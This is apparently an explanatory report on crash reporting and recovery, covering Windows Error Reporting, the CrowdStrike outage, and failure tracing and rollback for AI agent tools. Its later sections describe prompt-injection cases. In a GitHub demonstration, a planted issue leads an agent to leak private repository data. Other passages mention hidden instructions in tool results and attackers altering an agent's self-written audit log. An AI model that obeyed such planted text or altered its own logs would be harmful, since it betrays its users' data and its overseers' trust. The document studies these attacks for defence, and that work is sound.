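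People who send reports may also differ from those who don't. Companies could switch reporting off, or send reports to a private server and choose which ones to pass on to Microsoft, so office computers may be under-represented. Volunteers who test new versions of Windows are also unusual. While Microsoft was testing an update for Windows XP, nearly 5% of crash reports came from computers with overclocked processors, which run faster than their rated speed. After the release, the share fell to around 1%.

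Some failures prevent the computer from sending a report. Windows reports a kernel crash after it restarts, so a driver that crashes the computer early in every startup may leave no trace in the data. Other failures make one computer send many reports. In February 2007, malware called Renos caused the Windows desktop to crash and restart in an endless loop, and the number of reports rose to almost 1.2 million a day. A single computer sent 27,000 of them. Estimating how many people a bug affects therefore requires counting computers as well as reports.

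The infected computers were useless to their owners but could still connect to the internet, so they could report the crash and receive Microsoft's fix. The fix reduced the reports to under 100,000 a day within three days.

### Misfiled reports

WER's rules do not always produce one bucket per bug. Glerum and colleagues used the Office 2010 test to estimate how often one bug's reports were split across buckets. They counted the reports outside a bug's main bucket in cases where programmers had investigated two buckets and found the same cause. They also counted every report that was alone in its bucket.

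| Program | Total possibly misfiled | Outside the bug's main bucket | Alone in a bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 36.8% | 30.6% | 6.2% |
| Word | 28.1% | 19.3% | 8.8% |
| Excel | 21.6% | 17.2% | 4.4% |
| Outlook | 17.7% | 7.7% | 10.0% |

The researchers treat these totals as upper limits. They assumed that every bug occurs more than once, so a report without a match must be in the wrong place. In a test with only 9,000 users, some of these reports may have come from real but rare bugs.

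Splitting a bug across buckets makes it look less common than it is, so programmers may leave it until later, or two of them may investigate it separately. If two bugs share a bucket, the more common one can hide the other. This second problem partly corrects itself, because once programmers fix the common bug, they can see the other one in the remaining reports.

The journal version of *Debugging in the (Very) Large* estimates that up to 14% of kernel crash reports in 2008 shared a bucket with reports of a different bug. That may be too high, because it matches the sum of twelve monthly percentages in the original paper, which show how many reports Microsoft later moved to another bucket. If each is a percentage of that month's reports, the share moved over the whole year cannot be higher than the largest monthly figure, 3.66%, although Microsoft may have missed some misplaced reports.

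### Private data in memory

A copy of a program's memory can include whatever the user was working on, such as a password or part of a letter. WER cannot reliably filter this out because it has no information about what each piece of memory means, so Microsoft limits how much it collects. Most reports contain only a label, and a minidump includes little of the heap, the area where programs keep most of their working data. The software on the user's computer also removes serial numbers, and Microsoft allows its staff to use the reports only to debug and improve programs.

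These measures reduce the risk but do not remove it, because the stacks in a minidump can also hold private data. In 2009 computers sent the labels without encryption because they contained no customer data, but anyone watching the network could have learned which program had crashed and its version.

Glerum and colleagues mention two other approaches. Scrash lets a program's developer mark sensitive areas of memory, which the report then leaves out. Castro and colleagues proposed a system that sends no memory. It works out which conditions in the input trigger the error and reports those instead. This may protect users better, but it requires a lot of computation on a machine that has just failed.

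### Failures that do not crash

WER reports only failures that Windows can detect. If a network driver returns a packet one byte short, as in the example that Nooks could not handle, the driver has not crashed or hung, so Windows sends no report. If the program that receives the packet crashes later, the report may point to the wrong code.

Developers can add their own triggers that send a report if an action takes longer than it should or if a condition that should always be true is false. These triggers can detect failures that leave the program running, but only if the developer anticipated the problem and defined what counts as normal.

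Continuously monitoring working programs would reveal more, but Glerum and colleagues considered the overhead too high. In a 30-day study of MSN Explorer, less than 1% of users had any error, so monitoring every user would have slowed down more than 99 working computers for each one that failed. Crash reporting avoids this because it does almost nothing until something goes wrong.

### The Driver Quality Initiative

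In May 2026, at its first conference for Windows hardware engineers since 2018, Microsoft announced the Driver Quality Initiative, a programme to improve the tens of thousands of driver families in active use. Microsoft plans to judge drivers by stability, functionality, performance, power use and heat as well as by crashes. A Wi-Fi driver that prevents a laptop from sleeping, for example, might drain the battery every night without causing a crash report.

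Such measurements need data from computers that work normally, which would also give Microsoft a better comparison group for cases like the 96% driver. But these measurements are harder to interpret than a crash. A laptop may overheat because of a driver, a demanding game or dust in the fan, and only someone who knows what a device is supposed to do can judge whether its driver works properly. Collecting data all the time raises more privacy questions than collecting it after a failure.

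As part of the initiative, Microsoft also intends to move more drivers out of the kernel or replace them with its own, check driver makers and their code more strictly, and remove outdated or low-quality drivers from Windows Update. It wants to analyse problems faster by using driver symbols, which are files that translate an address in a driver into the name of a function. WER already had symbols for Microsoft's own programs in 2009.

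Some of this work has begun. Microsoft's *WinHEC Driver Quality Initiative updates for Windows 11*, which summarises changes up to summer 2026, reports that Microsoft now rejects a driver at signing if it contains a file known to cause problems, a check it used to make later in the publishing process. In October, InternetUA's *Intel почала впроваджувати нові вимоги Microsoft до драйверів Windows 11* (2026) reported that Intel was the first company to release drivers that follow early versions of the new practices, starting with Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. The full programme was not yet in place.

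Moving drivers out of the kernel will take longer. WinFuture's *WLAN, Kameras & Co* (2026) reports the schedule that Microsoft developer Mehmet Kucukgoz presented in November. Wi-Fi drivers are to start moving to user mode in 2027 and camera drivers in 2028. For graphics drivers and others that stay in the kernel, Microsoft intends to enforce tighter control from 2027 over how they access the memory of ordinary programs and which memory their devices can reach.

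These moves will also make system crash counts a less reliable measure of driver quality. Windows can restart a failed user-mode driver, so system crashes should become less common even if the drivers contain as many bugs as before.

Antivirus software, one of the two classes that did not improve between 2004 and 2006, is also starting to move out of the kernel. In November 2026 Microsoft released functions that let security products monitor and block activity from user mode. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) lists eight products that will adopt them, two by the end of 2026 and the others in the first half of 2027. But the kernel drivers may not disappear soon. CrowdStrike, whose faulty update caused the 2024 outage, describes the new functions as a way to "augment" its kernel-level protection.

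### Rolling back drivers from the cloud

WER can tell a user that a fix exists, but the user still has to install it. If a faulty driver has already gone out through Windows Update, its maker has to publish a corrected version or users have to remove the driver themselves. On 12 May 2026, Microsoft's *Introducing Cloud-Initiated Driver Recovery for Windows Update* (Garrettd, 2026) announced a feature that lets the company replace the driver remotely.

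The feature is part of the process by which Microsoft releases drivers gradually. A new driver first goes to a test group or to a small share of computers, while Microsoft evaluates its quality. According to Microsoft, recovery then works as follows:

1. Microsoft finds a quality problem and rejects the driver.
2. It creates a recovery request for that driver and the types of hardware that received it.
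3. Windows Update sends the instruction to the affected computers.
4. Each computer confirms that an approved replacement is available. This is either the version it had before or the next best one on Windows Update.
5. The computer removes the rejected driver and returns to the replacement.

The driver's maker does not have to act and can submit a corrected version later. If no approved replacement exists, the computer keeps the faulty driver, because a device with a bad driver may be more useful than one with none.

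Automatic recovery makes accurate diagnosis more important. If WER attributes a crash to the wrong driver, a programmer may waste a few days investigating that driver. If Microsoft rejects the wrong driver, it could remove working software from many computers and leave the real fault in place. The gradual release limits this danger, because a driver that Microsoft rejects early has reached relatively few people.

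The feature covers only drivers that Microsoft distributes through Windows Update, so it would not help someone who had installed a faulty driver from the maker's website. The computer also has to start and go online to receive the instruction. The computers infected with Renos malware could do that, but a computer that crashes early in every startup could not.

Microsoft planned to test the feature by hand on selected drivers from May to August 2026 and to make it automatic in September. Its summer summary still gave September as the target, but there seems to be no public confirmation that automatic rollbacks have begun. Microsoft's *Windows news you can use* (2026), a round-up published on 1 December, mentions improvements in how Microsoft services drivers, but that entry does not name the recovery feature.

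## Failure reporting and recovery for agent tools

Windows Error Reporting starts when Windows detects a crash or a hang. Agent tools can crash too, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can also fail silently, finishing with a wrong or unsafe result where an ordinary program would throw an exception. A crash-reporting service for tools would therefore miss many failures. Recovery is also harder, because removing a faulty tool doesn't reverse what it has already done.

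### Failures the runtime can detect

The runtime sends every tool call and receives every result, so it can detect some failures without understanding the task.

| What goes wrong | What the runtime sees |
|---|---|
| The server crashes or takes too long | A lost connection or a time-out |
| The arguments or the result do not match the schema | A schema error |
| The sandbox or an account refuses access | A denied permission |
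| The tool returns an error message as an ordinary result | A successful call |
| The tool returns a plausible wrong answer | A successful call |
| The agent sends a message nobody wanted | A successful call |
| The result contains a hidden instruction | A successful call |

Error messages that look like ordinary results seem to be common. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes a 2025 survey of 1,470 MCP servers from two marketplaces, in which GPT-4.1 planned test calls for each server's tools. MCP has a flag for marking a result as an error, but GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 (59%) of the 5,983 results without this flag as errors. Some of these calls probably failed because the researchers had no account with the service, so the figure doesn't measure how often tools fail in normal use. But a runtime that relied on the flag would have counted all 3,536 as successes. Some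 messages, such as "Please retry with 0 or fewer IDs," would also have been little help to an agent.

In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) read 170 failed agent runs and identified the first failure in each from which the agent did not recover. Going by their percentages, about 19 of these failures (11%) were invalid calls, blocked access or unreachable services, which a runtime could detect. Only one of the 19 was an invalid call, perhaps because an agent can often read the error message and try again. The most common failure, in about 52 runs (31%), was misreading a tool's output. Some of the runs used the older GPT-4o, so the proportions may differ for current agents.

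### What traces record and who receives them

Developers usually investigate a failed run with a trace, a timed record of its steps. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common trace formats, is developing one for AI agents. According to its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the record of a tool call should include the tool's name and, if available, its description. If the call fails, the record must also include an error type, such as `timeout`. The format has no field for the server's version.

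By default, OpenTelemetry's format leaves out prompts, model output, and tool arguments and results, because they can be large and may contain private information. For live systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing this text separately under its own access controls and putting only a reference to it in the trace.

The format may still change. The database company Greptime (2026) reported in May that the format's parts for AI models and MCP were still in development. A software library published in June, pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026), can pass a trace's identifier from an agent to an MCP server, so the records from both sides form one trace.

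Whoever runs the agent decides where its traces go, and nothing in the trace format sends them to the tool's developer. The developer of a remote server can record the requests that reach it but can't see what the model did with the results. The developer of a local server may learn of a failure only if the server sends data back or a user reports a bug. By contrast, Microsoft used Windows Error Reporting (WER) to give hundreds of companies reports about their own code.

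Agents also keep their own logs. Pirch and colleagues explain that the runtime's message list normally contains every tool call and result, although the user may see only part of it. These logs are not always reliable evidence. Li and colleagues point out that an agent writes its own audit log, so an attacker who controls the agent may be able to change it.

CVE lists publicly disclosed security flaws, and the AI Incident Database collects reports of harm, many from the news. Neither counts how often a particular tool fails, so they can't show that its failures doubled after an update.

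### Tools that interfere with one another

A failure can also come from combining tools that each work properly. Researchers at Microsoft call this tool-space interference. They give the example of an agent that can reach GitHub through a browser, a command line or an MCP server. If the agent switches to another branch in the browser, the command line stays on the old one, and the agent might then edit the wrong version of the code.

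The survey found several likely causes of interference:

- **Shared names.** The researchers found name collisions between 775 tools. The most common name, `search`, appeared on 32 servers. Some runtimes report an error if two connected tools have the same name, while others add a prefix to tell them apart.
- **Long results.** Half of the tools that the researchers called successfully returned no more than 98 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. But one returned 557,766 on average, more than GPT-5's entire context could hold. A result this long can leave no room for the results of other tools.
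- **Too many tools.** Most servers offered four tools or fewer, but the largest offered 256. OpenAI advised developers to aim for fewer than 20 at a time, because models chose less accurately from a long list.

The survey covered servers in a catalogue, so it doesn't show how often people connect tools that conflict. Newer models may also handle long lists and long results better. Still, a report that named only the tool in use at the time could identify the wrong one as the cause, so it would also need to list the other connected tools, much as a minidump lists the modules in memory.

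### Tracing a failed run to one step

The visible error may come many steps after the mistake that caused it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for tracing such failures, which contains failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, labeled with the agent and step responsible. The best results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent and 14.2% in identifying the step.

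Later methods trace how information moved between steps. Rafi and Kim (2026), in *FALAT*, took this approach, as did Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, whose system works as follows:

1. It links each step to the earlier steps whose content it used.
2. It marks steps that may have broken the task's requirements.
3. It follows the links from each marked step to find where the error came from and whether it affected the final answer.
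4. It selects the earliest error whose correction would have made the task succeed.

In one run, an agent had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. A web tool retrieved one ranking at step 12. At step 16 the agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it, and at step 19 it answered five instead of six. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error. A simpler rule that attributes failures to the last tool used might have selected the web tool, which had returned the right data.

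Barke and colleagues' system, AgentRx, instead generates checks from the tools' schemas and the earlier steps. When an agent said that a shop had 11 T-shirt options, AgentRx counted the options in the tool's result and found that the agent was wrong. Such checks can detect some plausible wrong answers, but only if the trace contains the correct information.

| Study | Failed runs tested | Correct step |
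|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Who&When | 14.2% |
| Rafi and Kim, 2026 | Who&When, systems generated by an algorithm | 46.0% |
| Rafi and Kim, 2026 | Who&When, systems designed by hand | 29.1% |
| Barke and colleagues, 2026 | Four groups of runs | 36% to 83% |
| Deng and colleagues, 2026 | Who&When | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, 2026 | Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark | 80.3% |

Much of the progress appears to come from better methods. When Deng and colleagues simply gave three 2026 models the whole record and asked for the faulty step, the models found it in at most 17.9% of Who&When runs. Run length also matters. AgentRx's 83% was for runs with a median of three steps, and its 36% for runs with a median of 33.

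The 80.3% result on Who&When Pro calls for more caution. The benchmark's failures come from inserting an error into an agent's run, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that this can leave clues to the error's location. In one of the systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the inserted error. A rule that always chose the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1. Models trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps.

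Models without this training lost at most nine points, so they had not relied much on the clue. Xu and Gao did not test DeFA, but it also uses models without special training, which makes its score more credible.

Their results on another benchmark, AFTraj, show why natural failures are a better test. A simple classifier that read one step at a time matched GPT-4.1 overall, at 50.3%. The classifier found 65.7% of the inserted errors but only 20.0% of the natural errors, while GPT-4.1 found 54.5% of the natural errors.

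Even people may not agree on a single faulty step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that keeps several reviewers' judgements, because they can reasonably disagree about what the agent should have done.

Another limitation is that these studies mostly look for mistakes by agents. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as an error if the agent invents something, makes a wrong tool call or mishandles a tool's error. A false answer from a tool would not itself count. AgentRx had a related problem when a database could not be reached, because most of its checks concerned how the agent had called the database and so pointed towards the wrong kind of failure.

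### A bucket label for tool failures

WER's bucket labels included the address of the failed instruction. A tool has no comparable address, but a runtime could build a label from five other fields:

| Field | Example | What it could help find |
|---|---|---|
| Server | `example-weather` | Which author should receive the report |
| Version | `2.1.0` | A faulty update |
| Tool | `get_weather` | A fault in one tool on the server |
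| Hash of the description | `7c1e…` | A change to the text the model reads |
| Error type | `timeout` | Different kinds of failure in the same tool |

Suppose agents call this tool 20,000 times a day and 100 calls (0.5%) time out. The author releases version 2.1.0, and half of the calls now go to it. Time-outs rise to 650 a day, 50 from the old version and 600 from the new one. The new version's failure rate is 6%, twelve times the old one's, so the update is probably the cause. Unlike WER, the runtime also handles successful calls, so it can calculate these rates directly.

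The hash would help if an author changed a tool's description but not its version number. If the new description no longer explained how to write dates, models might start sending them in the wrong format, and the resulting schema errors would appear in a new bucket. The operator of a remote server could change the program without changing any of the first four fields, but a sudden rise in errors would still be visible.

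The label would work best for time-outs, crashes and denied permissions. It would work less well for failures that depend on the model, because a model may call a tool differently each time. One fault could then produce several error types, and a new model could cause schema errors in an unchanged tool. Adding the model's name to the label would split every bucket further, so it would be better to send the name as extra data. Analysts could then check whether one model was unusually common among the failures, as Microsoft did with the driver found on 96% of crashing computers.

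Hidden instructions would usually trigger no report. In the weather server attack, for example, every call could finish on time and match its schema. A runtime could add a trigger for such cases, such as reporting whenever the agent writes to someone the user hasn't named. It would also need a way for users to report problems they notice later.

Diagnosing these failures requires the text that the model read, which may include private emails or passwords. The label could leave this text out, but an investigator would eventually need some of it. Collecting a few detailed reports for each bucket, as WER does, would limit both the exposure of private text and the time and money spent on analysis. Barke and colleagues' reviewers needed at least 20 minutes per run on average, while AgentRx's cheaper mode cost about $0.18. Users could review the text before sending it, although a long trace would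 be tedious to read.

A competitor could also forge thousands of failure reports to get a tool removed, since the label contains only a few short strings. Attackers have already inflated download counts on ClawHub. Counting installations instead of reports would stop one machine from dominating the data, but someone could still create many fake installations. A marketplace should therefore reproduce a failure before it removes a tool for everyone.

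An attacker could also put an instruction in an error message, hoping that a model sorting the reports would read it. A fixed list of error types would keep such text out of each report's label, but the detailed reports would remain untrusted.

### Removing a faulty tool

Once a marketplace has confirmed a fault, driver practice transfers fairly directly to local tools. A runtime could check a blocklist before starting a server and, if the installed version is listed, roll back to the last approved one, much as Windows Update does with a rejected driver. This works only if the older version is safe and still compatible with the services it uses.

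Users can't roll back a remote server, because its operator controls the program. The runtime can only disconnect and, if another tool is available, use that instead. The operator can install an earlier version, but users have to trust that the operator has done so.

A malicious tool's text may also remain in the agent's context or memory after the tool is removed. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the information an agent has accumulated from the changes it has made in the world. Recovery has to deal with both. A runtime can delete a poisoned forecast from an agent's memory, but the attacker may already have received the bank's message.

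### Undoing what a tool has done

In the Nooks experiments, restarting a driver could corrupt files, and restarting an agent can cause similar damage. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may repeat actions after a restart. If an agent crashes after making a payment but before recording it, it might pay again. A common safeguard is to give each payment a unique identifier so the payment service can recognise and ignore a duplicate request.

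Whether an action can be undone depends mostly on the action itself. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends deciding this in advance and requiring explicit permission for anything irreversible. The three main ways to prepare are to hold the action until a person or program has checked it, to record how to reverse it, and to plan another action to compensate for it.

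| Action | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | Write to a temporary copy | Restore the old version |
| Delete a record | Delay the deletion | Restore a saved copy, if there is one |
| Change a live server's settings | Often cannot wait | Apply the old settings again |
| Send a payment | Hold it for approval | Request a refund |
| Send an email | Hold it for approval | Send a correction |

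#### Staged writes

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is a runtime that holds back an agent's actions until it has checked the whole task. The agent writes to temporary copies of files, while messages and other outgoing requests wait in an outbox. Cordon also tracks which earlier results each action used. If the checks pass, it makes the file changes permanent and sends what is in the outbox. Otherwise it discards both.

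Cordon tracks where data came from, which helps when each step looks harmless on its own. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads error logs that contain an API key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on duty. Reading logs and sending updates are both normal parts of the job, but the message could reveal the key. Cordon can stop the message because it has a record that the summary came from the logs.

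Without protection, the agent carried out the forbidden action in all 45 test tasks. Versions of existing defences, such as sandbox rules and output filters, stopped 14 of these actions in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the tasks around risks that involve several steps, so the comparison favours Cordon. In a separate test with five scripted failures, Cordon restored the files in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent resumed correctly in all 15 checks.

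Staging is impractical when the agent needs a reply to continue. For example, an agent can't arrange a meeting if its invitations stay in the outbox until the task ends. Once Cordon has released a message, it can only record what happened and help someone respond.

#### Undo logs

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that staging does not work for many live systems. An agent repairing a cluster of servers often has to apply a change and see its effect before deciding what to do next. CoAgent therefore lets changes take effect immediately, but requires each tool to register how to reverse a change before making it. For a settings file, this means saving the old settings.

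The researchers used this to resolve conflicts between agents working at the same time. In one case, an agent was replacing a faulty program on several servers while another copied the program from one of them for a new release. The second agent copied the faulty version before it was replaced, even though both agents had done what their users asked.

On ten sets of tasks with such conflicts, CoAgent's results were within 5% of those from running the agents one at a time, and it finished 1.4 times as fast. Without coordination, only 13% of trials succeeded. The experiment shows that undo logs can work during a task, but the agents were cooperating and none of the tools were malicious. A malicious tool could register a false procedure for reversing its changes.

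Undoing a change also becomes harder as time passes. If a colleague has edited a file since the agent's mistake, restoring the old version would delete the colleague's edits too.

#### Compensating actions

When an agent can't reverse an action, it may be able to reduce the harm with another one, such as a refund or a correction. Database researchers described this approach, known as a saga, in 1987. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that adapt the idea to agents. When SagaLLM plans a task, it prepares a compensating action for each step, and if the task fails, it runs these actions in reverse order. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions, which a separate agent can work backwards through.

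SagaLLM relies on a language model to write the compensating actions, so they can contain mistakes too. A refund may not cover a bank's fees, and a correction cannot make someone forget a confidential email. Requiring approval beforehand is worth the delay for actions that cannot be fully undone.

Rollback is still rare in research on long-running agents. *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of the 435 works it reviewed offered any form of it. The survey also recommends linking every outside action to the information that led to it. If a weather server proved malicious, its users could find the emails and payments that depended on its forecasts, instead of reviewing everything the agent had done since they installed the server.

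## Case reports of the CrowdStrike outage and agent tool incidents

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Microsoft had certified and signed the driver that crashed, but the file that caused the crash had not gone through certification. Three incidents with agent tools in 2025 and 2026 were much smaller, but we know enough about their causes to examine which safeguards would have helped.

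### A rule with one field too many

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a security program that companies install on their computers. Its kernel driver, `csagent.sys`, watches for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor with new code, and between versions it sends out small content files with rules for recognising the latest attacks. A part of the sensor called the Content Interpreter reads these rules.

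In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor introduced a type of rule for attacks that misuse named pipes, which are channels that Windows programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that this type of rule had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm for months because every rule had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the interpreter never had to read the missing one.

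On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two new rules, one of which required a particular value in field 21. On each computer that received them, the crash happened as follows:

1. Windows notified the driver of activity on a named pipe.
2. The driver prepared a list of 20 memory addresses, each leading to one piece of information about the event.
3. The new rule told the interpreter to use the 21st address.
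4. The interpreter did not check the length of the list. It read the memory just past the end, which held a number that was not a valid address.
5. The code checked only that this number was not zero, then tried to read from that address.
6. The processor raised an exception in kernel mode, and Windows halted.

CrowdStrike had designed the interpreter to handle faulty content without crashing, but according to the Windows error message for this kind of fault, a program's usual error handling cannot catch it. Checking the length of the list would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added that check on 25 July.

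Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) confirms from crash reports that the driver read an invalid address. Microsoft did not trace how the content file caused this, so the explanation of the mismatch comes from CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike supported it with memory from a crashed computer, which shows 20 valid addresses followed by an invalid one.

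### Six checks that missed the error

The mismatch got past several layers of testing, mostly because the tests also used a wildcard in field 21.

| Check | Why it missed the error |
|---|---|
| Building the sensor | No step compared the number of fields with the number of values |
| Automated tests | All 12 test cases had a wildcard in field 21 |
| Stress test in March | The test rule accepted any value |
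| Four earlier releases of such rules | None of the rules used field 21 |
| Validation of the new rules | The validator assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values |
| Microsoft's certification | It covered the sensor with the content files available at the time |

The validator compared each rule with the written definition of its type, which listed 21 fields, but did not check how many values the sensor's code supplied. Running the new rules on one ordinary Windows computer would probably have exposed the error, since the driver failed the next time it had to apply them. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the rules without such a test because it trusted the validator, the stress test in March and the success of the earlier rules.

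CrowdStrike describes its content files as "configuration data" rather than code, which is why they do not need certification. This description is technically correct, but the rules in these files determine which memory the driver reads, so a bad rule can crash the kernel just as bad code can. The driver's signature remained valid during the outage because the driver had not changed.

### Every customer at once

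CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither safeguard applied to content files, so customers who had chosen an older version still got the faulty rule at once if that version was 7.11 or later.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was disproportionate because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

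A staged release would have greatly limited the damage. If the first stage had reached 1% of the computers that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike withdrew the file within 78 minutes, so waiting a few hours before the next stage would probably have been long enough to catch the fault. Staging would delay new rules for most customers, and these files are meant to respond quickly to new attacks. A delay of a few hours still seems reasonable, especially if CrowdStrike can shorten it for an attack that is already spreading.

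### Repairs by hand

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but did little for those that had. The driver loads early in startup to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs. An affected computer could therefore crash, restart and crash again before it could download the corrected file.

Microsoft's *KB5042421* gives instructions for repairing an affected computer. Someone had to turn it off with the power button, start it in safe mode (which loads only essential drivers), delete the faulty file from CrowdStrike's folder and restart. If BitLocker had encrypted the disk, they might also need that computer's recovery key. Some customers fixed the problem by restarting several times, presumably because the computer eventually downloaded the new file before it crashed.

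Microsoft later released a tool that automated most of these steps, but an administrator still had to start each affected computer from special boot media. At ten minutes each, repairing 8.5 million computers would take 1.4 million hours of work.

By 29 July, ten days after the crash, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so most of the repairs were probably complete. However, it includes sensors on computers that never crashed, so it does not show what share of the crashed computers were working again.

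### Staged deployment and remote repair

CrowdStrike now tests every new rule before release, including with specific values in each field. New rules go first to a small test group and then to larger and larger groups, with a pause after each stage to collect data. If problems appear, CrowdStrike can roll the rules back. Customers can also choose when and where to install content updates.

Microsoft required other security companies to adopt similar practices. In November 2024 it announced the Windows Resiliency Initiative, a programme to prevent such failures and make recovery easier. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), members of its antivirus partner programme must release updates gradually to successive groups of computers, monitor the results and test their incident response plans. Companies that do not comply can lose the right to sign their antivirus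 drivers. The rule on gradual release refers to product updates in general, so it should also cover files that driver certification misses.

The initiative also included quick machine recovery, a repair feature that Microsoft released in August 2025. It works from the Windows Recovery Environment, a small separate system that starts when Windows cannot. If a widespread fault stops computers from starting, Microsoft can send a fix to this environment over the network. In the CrowdStrike outage, such a fix could have deleted the faulty file without anyone visiting the computer.

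In November 2025 the feature worked over wired networks, and support for company Wi-Fi was still to come. Microsoft planned to switch it on by default only in Windows Home, leaving administrators to decide for Pro and Enterprise. The CrowdStrike outage mainly affected organisations, so many of the computers most likely to need this kind of repair would have it only if an administrator had enabled it in advance.

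### Moving security software out of the kernel

Staging limits how many computers a bad update reaches, but each computer it reaches can still crash. Microsoft advised security companies to keep only a small component in the kernel to collect data and block threats, and to read complex files in user mode. Microsoft had already moved its own font-reading code out of the kernel.

If CrowdStrike's interpreter had run in user mode, the same error would have crashed only one process. That process would have crashed again after a restart because it would have read the same file. The computer would have lost some of its protection, but it would have stayed online and could have downloaded the corrected file.

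The Windows endpoint security platform, a set of user-mode functions that Microsoft released in November 2026, lets security products do this work outside the kernel. According to Microsoft, the first release covers activity involving files, processes, the registry (where Windows stores settings) and Object Manager (which tracks system resources). If a security product or one of its rules causes a problem during startup, Windows has ways to restore the system. CrowdStrike expects to support the platform in Falcon in the first quarter of 2027.

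Security companies support the platform but want to keep their access to the kernel. After a meeting with Microsoft in September 2024, the antivirus company ESET said it "remains imperative that kernel access remains an option", as The Stack reported. The main reason, given by Sophos's chief executive, Joe Levy, in CRN's *Microsoft Won’t Evict Security Vendors From The Windows Kernel Anytime Soon*, is that attackers try to switch security products off. A kernel driver is harder to disable than an ordinary program, even for an attacker with administrator rights. Windows can also protect programs in user mode, but attackers have used vulnerable signed drivers to shut down protected security software.

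Another objection is that Windows did not offer replacements for everything these drivers do. Sophos described two file drivers, which recorded events in detail and blocked ransomware, and two network drivers, which inspected traffic for attacks. The platform's first release addresses some of the file functions, but Microsoft's description does not mention network traffic. Windows also required antivirus companies to supply a driver that loads early in startup, so they could not have left the kernel completely.

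Speed is another concern for products that check large amounts of network traffic. CrowdStrike also argues that kernel access is standard in the industry, and that security products made riskier changes to the kernel before Windows Vista. This fairly describes how the design developed, but it doesn't explain why a kernel driver had to interpret frequently changing rules. Antivirus drivers already stood out in Microsoft's crash data from 2004 to 2006 because they changed so often.

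Microsoft has not required security products to leave the kernel, so how much kernel code the platform removes will depend on each company.

### A malicious update to an email tool

The `postmark-mcp` package let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service, but Postmark had not published it. Koi Security (2025), in *First Malicious MCP in the Wild*, reported that the first 15 versions worked as expected. In September 2025, version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied (Bcc) every email to an outside address. A password reset or an invoice would still reach its recipient, so the user had no obvious reason to suspect anything.

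The cause was a deliberate change by the package's publisher. The usual safeguards did not apply because npm delivered the file that the publisher had uploaded, the user had authorised the tool to send email, and Postmark received valid requests. A model that resists prompt injection would not have helped either, because the server added the address after the model had written the email.

A sandbox that allowed connections only to Postmark would also have let the copies through, since Postmark itself delivered them. A gateway between the agent and the server would have checked the agent's request before the server added the hidden address. Catching the change would have required checking the final message after it left the server.

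Pinning the package to an earlier version would have stopped the attack if someone reviewed each update before accepting it. The suspicious line was easy to understand, so even a brief comparison of the two versions could have revealed it. A staged release is less useful against this kind of attack, because the new version caused no crashes or errors that would have warned the first users.

The publisher removed the package from npm after Koi Security made contact, but that did not uninstall it from users' machines. Koi Security estimated that about 300 organisations were affected, assuming that a fifth of the roughly 1,500 weekly downloads represented active use. Automated systems also download npm packages, so the true number could be much lower.

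### A leak through GitHub's own tool

The next case is a demonstration by security researchers, not an attack on real users. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner (2025), in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, connected an agent to GitHub's official MCP server, which lets an agent read and change code repositories. The account had one public repository and several private ones. The attack worked like this:

1. The researchers posted an issue in the public repository, as any stranger could. Its text asked for information about the author's other projects.
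2. The user asked the agent to look at the open issues.
3. The agent read the issue and followed its instructions, which brought information from the private repositories into the model context.
4. The agent proposed a change to the public repository that included this information, where anyone could read it.

The leaked details included the user's salary and plans to move abroad. GitHub's server worked correctly, and the account had permission for every step. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, since the agent used its owner's authority on a stranger's behalf.

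The agent ran on Claude 4 Opus, which was trained to resist such instructions, but the attack still succeeded. Newer models resist far more of these attacks, although none is completely reliable. As a second safeguard, the application asked users to approve each tool call by default, but the researchers noted that many people choose to allow all calls automatically.

An access token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak, because the agent could not have read the private ones. This is a simple form of least privilege, but it does not suit users who need the agent to work on both public and private repositories. For them, the researchers suggested limiting each session to one repository. The runtime could enforce this by blocking any call to a second repository, regardless of what the model had read.

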